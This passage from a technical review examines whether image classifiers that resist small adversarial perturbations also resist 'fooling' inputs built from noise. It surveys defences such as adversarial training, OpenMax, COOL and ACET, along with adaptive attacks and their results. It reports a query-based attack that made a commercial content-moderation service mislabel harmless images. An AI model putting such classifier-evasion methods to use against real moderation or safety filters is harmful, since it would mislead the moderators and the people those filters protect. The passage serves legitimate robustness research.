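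Adversarial examples therefore fill broad regions, as Goodfellow and colleagues predicted. But the same measurements are evidence against excessive linearity being the cause. Adversarial training moved the boundaries further from the images and also made them flatter. If linearity were the cause, we would expect flatter boundaries to go with greater vulnerability.

### Can one geometric account cover both?

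Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose that both weaknesses arise because the region a network confidently assigns to each class is enormous. They sampled these regions by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network's confidence in a class reached 90%. They then estimated how many directions the samples varied in. For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the samples varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. A region that extends in almost every direction will contain countless meaningless images, and Salvatore and colleagues argue that it must also pass very close to photographs of everything else. Across 18 networks, those that better resisted small perturbations had confident regions with fewer dimensions, and these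 regions lay further from random images.

The correlation is informative, but the two measurements are not independent. If a slight change to noise is enough to make a network confident, the samples remain almost as random as the noise they started from, and this alone gives a number close to 3,072.

A high-dimensional confident region also isn't necessarily close to a given input. In the version of the 1,000-input classifier where real inputs score +20 or −20, each confident region fills nearly half of space in all 1,000 dimensions, yet small perturbations still fail to change the classification. Salvatore and colleagues' simplified model, which treats a confident region as a randomly placed ellipsoid, leaves a similar gap. As the ellipsoid goes from few dimensions to all 3,072, its average squared distance from a random image falls from about 500 to about 50, but the standard CIFAR-10 budget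 of 8/255 per pixel value allows a squared distance of at most 3. In the least robust real networks, the measured distance fell almost to zero, so something besides the number of dimensions must bring their boundaries that close.

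## Does training against small perturbations stop fooling examples?

Adversarial training is the standard defence against small perturbations. The network learns from worst-case perturbed copies of its training images, each with its original label. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as two nested problems:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, x is an image with the label y, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as every change within an L-infinity budget. The inner maximum is the usual attack on a fixed network. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that it lowers the loss on the attacked image instead of the original. Each round of training has three steps:

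1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Attack each image with PGD, using the network's current weights.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images, keeping the original labels.

If the worst-case loss on an image is close to zero, no allowed perturbation of that image can fool the network. This guarantee is weaker in practice because PGD may miss the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues also found that a network needs much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to label ordinary images, since a boundary that must lie some distance from every image is more complicated than one that only has to separate the classes.

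This objective only covers images within the budget of a training image. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, and a budget of 8/255 lets each value vary over a range at most 16/255 wide. Together, the regions within budget of the training images fill at most about one part in 10³⁶⁸⁹ of the image space, and the objective does not penalise anything the network does outside them.

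For example, the earlier 1,000-input classifier whose real inputs score +20 or −20 solves the min-max problem almost perfectly. With a budget of 0.05, its worst-case loss is about 0.0000003, yet it is still highly confident about much of the noise it receives.

Adversarial training may still change how a network treats static, because the same weights process every input. But only experiments can show whether that change helps, because the training objective doesn't determine it.

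Certified training replaces the PGD search with a calculation. In a method that Zico Kolter and Eric Wong published in 2018, the calculation takes all the values that allowed perturbations could produce inside the network and encloses them in a larger convex shape. It then finds the worst case within that shape, and training lowers the loss for that case. If the right label still scores highest in the worst case, no allowed perturbation can change the prediction.

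The proof shows only that the network gives the same label to one image and all those close to it. If a network labels an image of static as "lion", a certificate for that image would prove that the network also labels all nearly identical static as "lion".

### How robust are the best networks?

For CIFAR-10, the usual L-infinity budget is 8/255. In April 2026, the top network on the RobustBench leaderboard correctly labelled 73.71% of test images under AutoAttack and 93.68% without an attack. Its training data included 300 million additional synthetic images. Another network, MeanSparse, reached 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to its design reduced this to 73.10%. Mądry and colleagues' network scored 44.04%, and an ordinary network scored zero.

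The usual perturbation budget on ImageNet is 4/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives 62.12% as the best accuracy under AutoAttack on RobustBench at that budget, from a network with 78.80% accuracy on unaltered images. But the newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, and *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported 71.54% on ImageNet under AutoAttack, a clear improvement if the budget was the same.

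Robustness still reduces accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design and found an average loss of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Certified training has reduced accuracy much more. A certified network from 2020 on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has a provable accuracy of 32.24%, but labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

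The scores may also be inflated, because images in the huge synthetic training sets can closely resemble the benchmark's test images, as Pan, Tang and colleagues point out in *Rethinking RobustBench*.

All these scores come from real test images and perturbed copies of them, so a network could have the best score in the table and still label every image of static with complete confidence.

### Attacks that start from unrelated images

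In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) tested robust networks on images outside the neighbourhoods that training covers. They took images that belonged to none of a network's classes and perturbed them within a normal budget until the network gave them a chosen label. They called the results out-of-distribution (OOD) adversarial examples.

The study used 11 networks, each trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The starting images came from those three datasets, the VOC12 photograph collection, 10,000 photographs from the internet, and Gaussian noise. The noise had a mean pixel value of 127 and a standard deviation of 50, on a scale from 0 to 255. The attack ran PGD for 100 to 1,000 steps towards a randomly chosen class other than the network's original answer.

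The attack soon reached 100% success against an undefended CIFAR-10 network, whether it started from familiar or unfamiliar images. The table shows how often it produced the chosen label on four robust networks.

| Starting images | Adversarial training, MNIST (ε = 0.3) | Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 (ε = 8/255) | Certified training, MNIST (ε = 0.1) | Certified training, CIFAR-10 (ε = 8/255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
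| MNIST digits | 1.5% (familiar) | 5.1% | 0.6% (familiar) | 3.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.6% | 22.9% (familiar) | 67.2% | 15.1% (familiar) |
| ImageNet | 97.2% | 44.9% | 72.1% | 23.4% |
| VOC12 | 99.3% | 54.9% | 68.7% | 26.4% |
| Internet photographs | 95.4% | 46.3% | 58.4% | 19.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 100% | 87.9% | 79.0% | 29.1% |

On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the attack worked almost four times as often on noise as on real CIFAR-10 images. The gap was far larger on MNIST, where the attack almost never worked on real digits but nearly always worked on anything else. The certified CIFAR-10 network is a less fair test, because its designers trained it only for perturbations of up to 2/255. Training it for 8/255 would have reduced its accuracy on unaltered images to 27.1%.

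Two results in the study go against the general pattern. Handwritten digits were a poor starting point for attacks on the CIFAR-10 networks, perhaps because of their simple structure. Noise was also not always an easier starting point than real images. Against adversarial logit pairing, an ImageNet defence that other researchers had already broken, the attack worked on 99.4% of real ImageNet images but only 48.5% of noise images.

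The attack's success also depends on the target class. Starting from noise, attacks on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network succeeded 87.9% of the time with random targets, but only 7.1% of the time when the target was the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. If the random targets were spread evenly over the nine available classes, the attack must have reached the other eight about 98% of the time. Doubling the perturbation budget to 16/255 raised the success rate of attacks starting from noise to 100%, even for the least likely class.

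Sehwag and colleagues kept a limit on perturbation size to measure how close successful inputs lie to an arbitrary starting point, but acknowledged that an attacker who starts from noise could ignore this limit. The success rates are probably high because training moves the classifier's boundaries away from real images, but nothing in it moves them away from noise.

### What kind of input is this?

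An OOD adversarial example is made with a small change, like a classic adversarial example, but the classifier should refuse it, like a fooling example. Whether people can recognise it depends on the starting image. A perturbed image of a bedroom still looks like a bedroom, while noise changed by 8 steps per pixel still looks like noise, so it fully meets the definition of a fooling example.

The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 86% on these perturbed noise images when the attack succeeded, and 52% on plain noise. An undefended network of the same design averaged 97% on plain noise. The adversarially trained MNIST network averaged 92% on plain noise, about the same as the undefended digit classifier that Hendrycks and Gimpel tested. Adversarial training can therefore make a network less confident about noise, but a small perturbation can undo much of that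 benefit.

Recognisable starting images matter for practical attacks. Sehwag and colleagues attacked Clarifai's commercial content moderation service, using only the confidence scores it returned. They took 30 harmless images (digits, pictures of clothing and noise) that the service had classified as "safe". With about 3,000 queries on average, they could make the service assign every image to any of its four other categories, such as "explicit" or "drugs", with a mean confidence of 0.7. Someone who uploaded many such images could waste human moderators' time. A small perturbation suits this attack because the image has to stay harmless.

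They also printed custom signs that a traffic sign classifier classified as real traffic signs. This attack succeeded 95.2% of the time under varying physical conditions, but it allowed unlimited changes within a chosen area of the sign.

### Does adding an OOD detector help?

One defence is to put an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector in front of the classifier. Sehwag and colleagues tested two on CIFAR-10 networks, setting the thresholds to accept 95% of familiar images. Without an attack, the detectors caught close to 85% of unfamiliar images.

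Liang and colleagues' detector, ODIN, adjusts the image and the network's scores before applying a confidence threshold. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, it missed between 68.8% and 81.6% of perturbed images from the four picture collections. With 16/255, it missed at least 97.4%, and 99.8% of those that started as handwritten digits. The attack needed no special term to evade ODIN, because raising the network's confidence in a chosen class also makes a confidence-based detector more likely to accept the image as familiar.

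Noise was an exception with one network design, where ODIN missed only 4.2% of perturbed noise images. With another design, it missed nearly all of them.

The second detector relied on a network trained to be unsure about artificial images near the edge of the data. It missed at most 47.5% of perturbed images. Even an attack with no limit on perturbation size did not come close to a 100% success rate. Sehwag and colleagues suspected that this was due to uninformative gradients rather than real resistance.

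Tests of MagNet showed the opposite pattern. This defence compares each image with a copy rebuilt by an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct real data. On MNIST, an attack designed to evade MagNet succeeded on 32.3% of real digits but on at most 1.2% of unrelated images. The autoencoder rebuilt unrelated images so poorly that their reconstruction error was about ten times MagNet's threshold. On CIFAR-10 this advantage disappeared, and the attack succeeded on more than 90% of images, whether they started as familiar photographs, unfamiliar photographs or noise.

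In a follow-up, Song, Sehwag and colleagues (2020), in *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning*, attacked six detectors together with the classifier behind them. Their attack looked for an image x, within a budget of 8/255, that would

minimise λ · D(x) + loss(f(x), T)

where D(x) is the detector's suspicion score, T is the chosen class, and λ sets how much weight the attack gives to evading the detector. This is an adaptive attack, and the researchers kept the λ that worked best. They then repeated the tests with an adversarially trained classifier.

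The table shows how often each detector accepted plain noise images, and how often perturbed internet photographs both passed the detector and got the chosen label. The first figure in each cell is for an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, and the second is for an adversarially trained one.

| Detector | What it measures | Plain noise accepted | Attack success from photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | Adjusted confidence | 13.3% → 99.9% | 100% → 29.3% |
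| Outlier Exposure | Confidence, after training to be unsure on sample unfamiliar images | 0% → 93.7% | 99.8% → 29.6% |
| Network Agnostophobia | The same, with a different training method | 0% → 0% | 99.4% → 47.2% |
| Mahalanobis | Distance from the nearest class in the network's internal features | 0% → 0% | 96.8% → 38.4% |
| Autoencoder | Error in rebuilding the image | 0% (does not use the classifier) | 99.2% → 45.6% |
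| Deep-SVDD | Distance outside a sphere fitted around the training data | 18.4% (does not use the classifier) | 100% → 52.7% |

Adversarial training made the targeted attack much harder against every detector, even though the photographs were unfamiliar. But with ODIN and Outlier Exposure, it also led the system to accept nearly all plain noise. It also raised the share of unaltered internet photographs that ODIN accepted from 30.3% to 70.9%.

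Song and colleagues attribute this to the network's internal features. In a two-dimensional plot of features from the last convolutional layer, CIFAR-10 images were clearly separate from unfamiliar images in the ordinary network but overlapped with them in the adversarially trained one. Such plots distort distances, so they are only suggestive, but the detection rates show directly that the adversarially trained network lost something useful for rejecting unfamiliar images.

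The attack's success rate therefore depends heavily on whether the attacker needs a particular label. With ODIN as the detector and the adversarially trained classifier, the attack gave noise the chosen label and got it past the detector only 7.2% of the time. An attacker who would accept any label could submit the noise unchanged and get past the detector 99.9% of the time. Reporting only the targeted success rate would make this system look well protected.

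### Training on unfamiliar images as well

Ordinary adversarial training doesn't include unfamiliar images, because none of the existing labels would be right for them. Sehwag and colleagues therefore added a background class that meant "none of these". They trained a CIFAR-10 network on perturbed CIFAR-10 images with their usual labels, and on perturbed unfamiliar images with the background label. An attack succeeded only if the network gave the image the CIFAR-10 class the attacker had chosen.

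The background images came from either one collection or four (MNIST, ImageNet, VOC12 and the internet photographs), with 5,000 images and a separate background class for each collection. Training always used perturbations of up to 8/255 and never included noise. The table shows the attack's success rate.

| Starting images | No background class, 8/255 | ImageNet added, 8/255 | All four added, 8/255 | No background class, 16/255 | All four added, 16/255 |
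|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 22.9% | 21.2% | 21.1% | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| ImageNet | 44.9% | 7.4% | 8.6% | 83.8% | 49.0% |
| VOC12 | 54.9% | 36.3% | 31.6% | 91.0% | 80.2% |
| Internet photographs | 46.3% | 34.7% | 1.3% | 83.9% | 43.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 51.4% |

This worked well against perturbations up to the limit used in training, and it reduced accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images only slightly. Accuracy fell by at most 1 percentage point with one added image collection and by 3.1 points with all four. Some of the protection carried over to collections that were not in the training data. Adding only ImageNet images completely stopped the attack that started from noise.

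The protection was much less reliable at twice the budget. With all four collections added, the attack still worked on 80.2% of VOC12 images, even though VOC12 was in the training data. Results for attacks starting from noise varied widely. At 16/255, they succeeded 5.4% of the time when the added images came from ImageNet, 51.4% when they came from all four collections, and 100% when they came from VOC12 alone. A designer probably could not have predicted these differences, which is a serious weakness when attackers can choose any starting image. Sehwag and colleagues named robustness to all unfamiliar inputs as the main unsolved problem.

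The CIFAR-10 row hardly changes at either budget, so training the network to reject perturbed images from outside its classes did not help it label perturbed images of its own classes.

### Do robust networks produce recognisable images?

The best evidence that adversarial training helps against fooling examples comes from the images that robust networks label with confidence. In 2019, Dimitris Tsipras, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues showed that when a search changes an image until an adversarially trained network confidently assigns it a class, the result often looks like that class to people. The same search on an ordinary network usually produces faint noise or meaningless patterns. Feather and colleagues' metamers also support this conclusion, as does Gaziv and colleagues' finding that perturbations changed what people saw only when they came from an adversarially trained network.

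A plausible reason is that an adversarially trained network cannot rely on signals so faint that a small perturbation reverses them. A search therefore has to make larger changes to raise the network's score for "dog", and these are more likely to be ones that people also associate with dogs.

In a 2020 study described by Reznik and colleagues, Tal Golan and colleagues tested this directly. They synthesised images of digits and small photographs on which two networks strongly disagreed, then asked people to classify them. When only one of the networks was adversarially trained, people tended to agree with it. But when both networks were robust, the images were often unrecognisable to people, even though each network had labelled them confidently.

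These findings are compatible because they concern different searches. Following the gradient towards "dog" shows what a robust network responds to most readily, which may well look like a dog, but it doesn't show that everything the network labels "dog" looks like one. An attacker who wants an unrecognisable image can search differently, for example by starting from noise and keeping the changes small, as Sehwag and colleagues did.

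Salvatore and colleagues' measurements suggest that training against small perturbations partly protects against fooling examples, since the regions of images that the more robust networks classified confidently were smaller and further from random images. An attacker may have to work harder to find static that such a network classifies confidently, and simple searches will more often produce something recognisable.

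Reznik and colleagues' 2026 experiment makes it doubtful that higher leaderboard scores will close the gap between networks and people. The robust networks matched people's choices no more often than chance on the images made to target them, even when all ten people who saw an image agreed on its label. Among 17 other robust networks, the researchers found no significant correlation between accuracy under PGD and agreement with people. Their explanation is that adversarial training controls a network's answers only close to natural images and gives no direct guidance on where class boundaries should lie farther away.

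## Why can a classifier that rejects noise still be misled by a perturbed photograph?

Adversarial training shapes a network's outputs for inputs near its training images. Other defences cover the rest of the image space by training the network to assign low confidence to unfamiliar inputs or to reject them. Some of these defences work very well against noise, but a perturbed photograph is harder to handle because it is almost as similar to the training images as the original is.

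The perturbation that changed the 1,000-input classifier's label moved every value by 0.05, so its L2 length is 0.05 × √1,000, or about 1.6. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 has an L2 length of about √1,000, or 32. Suppose we add a rule that rejects any input too far from the average training input, and that real inputs lie at distances of 2 to 5 from this average. To accept all of them, the threshold must be at least 5. A real input at a distance of 3 can be at most 4.6 away after the perturbation, whatever its direction, so the rule accepts it and the classifier still mislabels it. The noise is at least about 32 away, so the rule rejects it. Any threshold between 5 and 25 gives the same results. A threshold of 3 would catch some perturbed inputs, but it would also reject many real ones.

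Measuring distance inside the network instead of in pixels doesn't necessarily help. The perturbation moves the classifier's score a long way, from +2 to −3, but a real input of the second class would also score close to −3. Judged by its score alone, the perturbed photograph looks like a fairly typical member of the wrong class.

### An extra class for fooling images

The most direct way to teach a classifier to reject inputs is to add an extra class, such as Sehwag and colleagues' background class. Nguyen and colleagues had tried this earlier. They evolved CPPN images to fool a network, added them to the training data as an extra class, trained a new network, and then evolved images to fool that one.

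"Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled" describes adding 6,000 fooling images to the MNIST training set, about as many as there are of each digit, and 1,000 more in each later round. By the fifteenth network, a quarter of the training set was fooling images, but a search still found unrecognisable images that the network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence.

Retraining worked much better on ImageNet. With 9,000 fooling images in the extra class, the median confidence that the search reached fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. The extra class had about seven times as many images as an ordinary class, and retraining did not prevent fooling without that imbalance.

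Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the two results differ because CPPN images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits. To see what the ImageNet network had learned, they tested it on 70 recognisable CPPN images from Picbreeder. It put 45 of them in the fooling class, although it had not been trained on CPPN images like them. The network had apparently learned what CPPN images look like in general, rather than how to tell whether an image shows anything. If so, it probably won't reject static, or a photograph with a faint perturbation.

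Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network until it made no errors on Gaussian noise, without reducing its accuracy on digits. Changing a noise image by one fast gradient sign step was enough to fool the network again.

In *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017) added a class called NULL and trained the network to put perturbed images in it. The larger the perturbation, the more probability the training target moves from the original label to NULL. They designed this defence against black-box attackers who work with a substitute network. Such attacks can work with little data. When the attacker had 100 labelled digits to train the substitute and no access to the target network, targeted adversarial examples that changed a tenth of the pixels transferred 66% of the time.

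Hosseini and colleagues report that NULL labelling resists these attacks and keeps the network's accuracy on unaltered images. However, an attacker who has the weights can search for a perturbation that lowers both the NULL output and the output for the right label.

### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult designed OpenMax to replace the softmax in an already trained network. It checks whether the pattern of all the raw scores (1,000 for ImageNet) is normal for the class with the highest score. A photograph of a hammerhead shark, for instance, also raises the scores for other sharks, whales and large fish, but not for baseballs.

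Preparing OpenMax takes two steps:

1. For each class, average the score lists of all the training images that the network labels correctly.
2. Measure how far each of those images is from the average, and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest distances.

When a new image arrives, OpenMax measures its distance from the averages of the few highest-scoring classes. The Weibull models turn each distance into a probability that the image is an outlier for that class. OpenMax then moves a corresponding part of that class's score to a new "unknown" class and converts all the scores to probabilities as usual.

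As a simplified example, suppose an image scores 10, 3 and 2 for three classes, and is 90% likely to be an outlier for the top class. OpenMax moves 9 of the 10 points to "unknown". The scores become 1, 3, 2 and 9, which gives "unknown" a probability of 99.6%. Ordinary softmax would have given the top class 99.9%.

This works against ordinary fooling images because the search that produces them raises one score without regard to the overall pattern. The search often lowers the other scores, since that also raises the target's softmax probability. Bendale and Boult found that OpenMax did significantly better than a threshold on softmax confidence when tested on the ImageNet validation photographs plus thousands of fooling images and pictures from unknown classes.

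OpenMax's developers expected mixed results for small perturbations. OpenMax rejected a photograph of a hammerhead that had been perturbed to be classified as a "scuba diver", because the score pattern was wrong for a diver. After they blurred the image, OpenMax labelled it a hammerhead with a probability of 0.79. But they wrote that the method would fail if the attacker chose a similar class, such as the great white shark, whose normal score pattern is almost the same. They left adversarial examples out of their measurements because the result would depend mostly on which pairs of classes they picked. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) notes that OpenMax can reject fooling images but does not directly focus on adversarial inputs.

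Bendale and Boult also hoped that any image which got past OpenMax would look like its class to people, since it would need the right score for one class and suitable scores for the 999 others. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness*, put this to the test. Their attack chooses a target list of scores t and follows the gradient to reduce

½‖t − f(x)‖²

where f(x) is the list of raw scores for image x. They used two kinds of target. The ordinary one was 100 for the chosen class and −100 for every other class. The other was the class average that OpenMax itself uses, which makes this an adaptive attack.

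The researchers started from eight photographs, two CPPN images and two images of random noise, and tried to perturb each one so that it would be classified as each of the other ImageNet classes. Before the perturbations, OpenMax had labelled the photographs correctly and called the other four images "unknown". The table shows the range of success rates.

| Starting images | Softmax, ordinary target | Softmax, class average | OpenMax, ordinary target | OpenMax, class average |
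|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 photographs | 99.3–100% | 96.9–100% | 64.5–91.0% | 97.2–100% |
| 2 CPPN images | 99.6–99.9% | 95.0–97.9% | 72.9–81.8% | 94.7–98.2% |
| 2 noise images | 99.0–99.9% | 95.0–96.1% | 75.3–79.3% | 95.1–95.6% |

OpenMax gave some protection against the ordinary attack and almost none against the adaptive one. The changes were also tiny. The noise images stayed at 0.999 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical, so they were still noise when OpenMax accepted them as goldfish or another class. Matching 1,000 scores leaves an attack plenty of freedom, because a picture of this size has 150,528 values to adjust.

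The study was small, with twelve images and one network, though each image had about 1,000 targets. The attack also stopped as soon as the label changed, so the success rates don't measure how confident OpenMax became. They still show that OpenMax rejects fooling images mainly when nobody has designed them to get past it.

### Several outputs for each class

Kardan and Stanley's competitive overcomplete output layer (COOL) gives every class several output units instead of one and applies a single softmax across all the units. With five units per class, the training target for each unit of the correct class is a probability of 0.2. At test time, the network multiplies each class's five outputs and rescales the product so that five outputs of 0.2 give 1.

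The product is high only when the units' outputs are similar. If the outputs are 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, they add up to 1, but the rescaled product is 0.19. The units start from different random weights, and the softmax lets one output rise only if others fall. Training forces the outputs to be similar near the training data, but nothing does so elsewhere, so they tend to diverge and the confidence drops.

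Kardan and Stanley attacked the network by training a second one, with full access to the first, to produce fooling images. They made 20 attempts for each MNIST digit and counted an attempt as successful if the first network's confidence passed 99% within 10,000 updates.

| | Ordinary network | COOL network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test digits | 99.14% | 99.18% |
| Successful fooling attempts | 100% | 47% |
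| Average updates needed | Fewer than 13 | More than 5,000 |

Unaltered random noise never fooled the COOL network, and no attempt produced a false "1". These are improvements made without reducing accuracy, but an attacker who succeeds 47% of the time can try again. A longer search might also do better, as it did when static was used against AlexNet.

COOL may be less useful on photographs. In another experiment, Kardan and Stanley trained five separate networks on two classes each and then merged them, so each network had to give low outputs for the other eight classes. On MNIST test digits, COOL raised the merged convolutional network's accuracy from 79.4% to 87.6%. On CIFAR-10 photographs, it raised training accuracy from 64.2% to 74.3% but slightly lowered test accuracy, from 48.6% to 47.1%. COOL evidently fit the training photographs so closely that it excluded many new photographs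 of the same classes.

Kardan and Stanley state that COOL is meant for fooling examples, not small perturbations, and its design gives no obvious reason to expect it to stop the latter as well. Units that agree throughout the area around the training data may well agree on a perturbed digit too, even when their label is wrong.

### Training on worst-case noise

Hein and colleagues, who had proved that ReLU networks become ever more confident far from the data, compared the two threats. They trained networks in three ways and tested each on noise, on noise that an attacker had optimised, and on perturbed test images.

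Plain training uses only the labelled images. Confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA) fills half of each training batch with noise images and penalises the network for any confidence on them. The penalty is lowest when all the classes get equal probability, which on CIFAR-10 means a confidence of 10%. Adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET) first uses PGD to change each noise image so that the network's confidence is as high as possible, then penalises the confidence on the result:

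minimise: the average over (x, y) of L(f(x), y) + λ · the average over noise images z of [ the maximum over u of log c(u) ]

Here L is the usual loss on a training image x with label y, c(u) is the confidence on image u, and u must stay within an L-infinity distance of 0.3 from z. With λ set to 1, noise and real images count equally. The formula closely resembles the one for adversarial training, except that the attacker starts from noise instead of a photograph, and the classifier should give low confidence instead of the original label.

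Half of the noise images were training images with shuffled pixels, and half were uniformly random pixels. Hein and colleagues blurred all of them and stretched their contrast to create some larger shapes. ACET training used 40 PGD steps per noise image, and the tests used 200. The next table gives the results for CIFAR-10, with confidence as the detection score. Each cell shows the AUROC for telling that kind of input from ordinary test images, followed by the network's average confidence on that input.

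| Input | Plain | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.827 (83%) | 1.000 (10%) | 1.000 (10%) |
| Adversarial noise | 0.035 (100%) | 0.032 (99%) | 0.999 (11%) |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.850 (80%) | 0.978 (33%) | 0.981 (26%) |
| Photographs from other classes (CIFAR-100) | 0.856 (76%) | 0.850 (76%) | 0.852 (76%) |
| Perturbed test images | 0.034 (100%) | 0.014 (100%) | 0.512 (63%) |

The detector's AUROC of 0.035 is far worse than chance, since it nearly always ranks adversarial noise as more familiar than a real photograph.

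CEDA completely solved plain noise but did nothing about adversarial noise, the kind that Goodfellow and colleagues had found with a single gradient step. ACET solved both, which makes it a strong defence against fooling examples that start from noise. It also did not reduce accuracy, since its error rate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images was 8.44%, compared with 8.87% after plain training.

On perturbed test images, ACET has an AUROC of 0.512, which is no better than guessing. ACET helps less as inputs get closer to the training data. It is fully effective against noise and helps a lot with house numbers, but it doesn't help with CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much like those in CIFAR-10.

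ACET practically never penalises confidence near a photograph, because a noise image is almost never within 0.3 of a photograph in all 3,072 values. Hein and colleagues chose noise as the starting point so that the penalised region would have negligible overlap with the region around photographs. If the two overlapped substantially, one half of the training objective would reward confidence on the same images where the other half penalised it. But adversarial examples lie near photographs, so this choice also leaves them out of the penalty.

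Even so, ACET improved detection of perturbed images on every dataset, which Hein and colleagues call somewhat unexpected:

| Training data | Adversarial noise: plain | CEDA | ACET | Perturbed test images: plain | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.031 | 0.998 | 0.992 | 0.358 | 0.549 | 0.692 |
| SVHN | 0.004 | 0.062 | 1.000 | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.778 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.999 | 0.034 | 0.014 | 0.512 |
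| CIFAR-100 | 0.000 | 0.015 | 0.998 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.267 |

The AUROC understates the gain on CIFAR-10. With a threshold that accepts 95% of real test images, the ACET network accepted 59% of the perturbed ones, whereas guessing would accept 95%. Together with the average confidence of 63%, this suggests that the network gave about four in ten perturbed images nearly equal probabilities for every class and gave the rest almost full confidence, higher than for most real photographs. On SVHN the network accepted only 28% of perturbed images, but on CIFAR-100 it accepted 97.5%.

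These partial gains may arise because perturbed images lie slightly off the data manifold, as Hein and colleagues had hoped. The perturbations were also large, with a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on the other datasets. For CIFAR-10, this is about three times the usual 8/255, so the results may not carry over to smaller changes. All of these figures measure rejection, not correct labelling.

ACET's protection against noise is also incomplete. When Hein and colleagues tested ACET on scaled-up and clipped noise, the network trained on SVHN was still more than 95% confident on half of the images. That share was 3.4% for CIFAR-10 and zero for CIFAR-100.

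### Recent scores that address both threats

Several newer methods compute a better score than the network's confidence without changing the network. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025) proposes one that uses many layers. For each layer, the method estimates which classes the image's internal values point to, based on the training images that produced similar values. It then compares these estimates with the typical pattern across layers for the predicted class. If most layers pointed to "dog" and only the last ones to "truck", the score would be low.

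They tested the score on CIFAR-100 with VGG16 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. On unfamiliar pictures of places, its AUROC was 0.85 with VGG16 and 0.88 with ViT-B/16, compared with 0.84 for plain confidence on both. The advantage was much larger against PGD with a budget of 8/255, where the score's AUROC was 0.79 and 0.87, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 for plain confidence. But plain confidence did about as well or better against two attacks that stop as soon as the label changes, because the resulting images have low confidence anyway. All four attacks tested were designed only to fool the classifier, not to produce a normal record across the layers. Doing both would be an obvious thing for an attacker to try, since metamers show that a search can match a chosen layer almost exactly.

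Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested an adaptive attack. Their score measures how stable a prediction is under six mild changes to the picture: a two-degree rotation, slightly more brightness, slightly more contrast, faint noise, blur and JPEG compression. The idea is that an attacker tunes a perturbation to exact pixel values, so a little blur may undo it. The score is the average of two numbers: the share of changes that leave the label the same, and one minus the average change in confidence. If four of the six changes leave the label the same and confidence moves by 0.1 on average, the score is (0.67 + 0.9) / 2, or about 0.78.

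They compared this score with others on 14 CIFAR-10 networks, first using ordinary PGD. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing each kind of input from ordinary test images.

| Score | PGD, 4/255 | PGD, 8/255 | House numbers | CIFAR-100 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 0.105 | 0.023 | 0.890 | 0.853 |
| Consistency under all six changes | 0.800 | 0.726 | 0.841 | 0.844 |
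| Consistency under noise only | 0.224 | 0.061 | 0.910 | 0.846 |
| Movement of internal features under the six changes | 0.936 | 0.888 | 0.768 | 0.811 |

The score that worked best against perturbations worked worst on unfamiliar pictures, and with the score that worked best for house numbers, perturbed images nearly always passed as familiar. The consistency score worked fairly well on both, though slightly worse than plain confidence on unfamiliar pictures, and it requires seven passes through the network for each image.

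For the adaptive attack, Kalita and Singh rewarded the attacker for changing the label and also for keeping the new prediction stable under the six changes. A weight λ sets how much stability matters. They ran this attack on four of the networks:

| Budget | λ | Attacks that changed the label | AUROC of the consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
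| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 |

Taken alone, the fall from about 0.80 to 0.09 overstates the detector's failure. Only 6% of the attacks at that setting changed the label, so the detector was mostly failing to flag pictures that the classifier still got right. The setting with λ = 1 is more informative because seven in ten attacks at 4/255 changed the label. There, the detector was only moderately better than guessing at spotting the attacked images.

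Among the attacked images, the consistency score still separated wrong predictions from right ones, with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.87 at every setting, so it was apparently difficult to make a prediction both wrong and stable. This result comes from one form of attack with 20 steps, and Kalita and Singh do not claim robustness against stronger attacks.

These experiments did not run the corresponding test for fooling examples on either the multi-layer score or the consistency score. The unfamiliar inputs were ordinary, unoptimised pictures, such as house numbers and places. An attacker could start from static and search for an image that the classifier labels confidently and that is stable under blur and rotation, with no budget to limit the search.

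## Do defences that model the data itself catch small perturbations?

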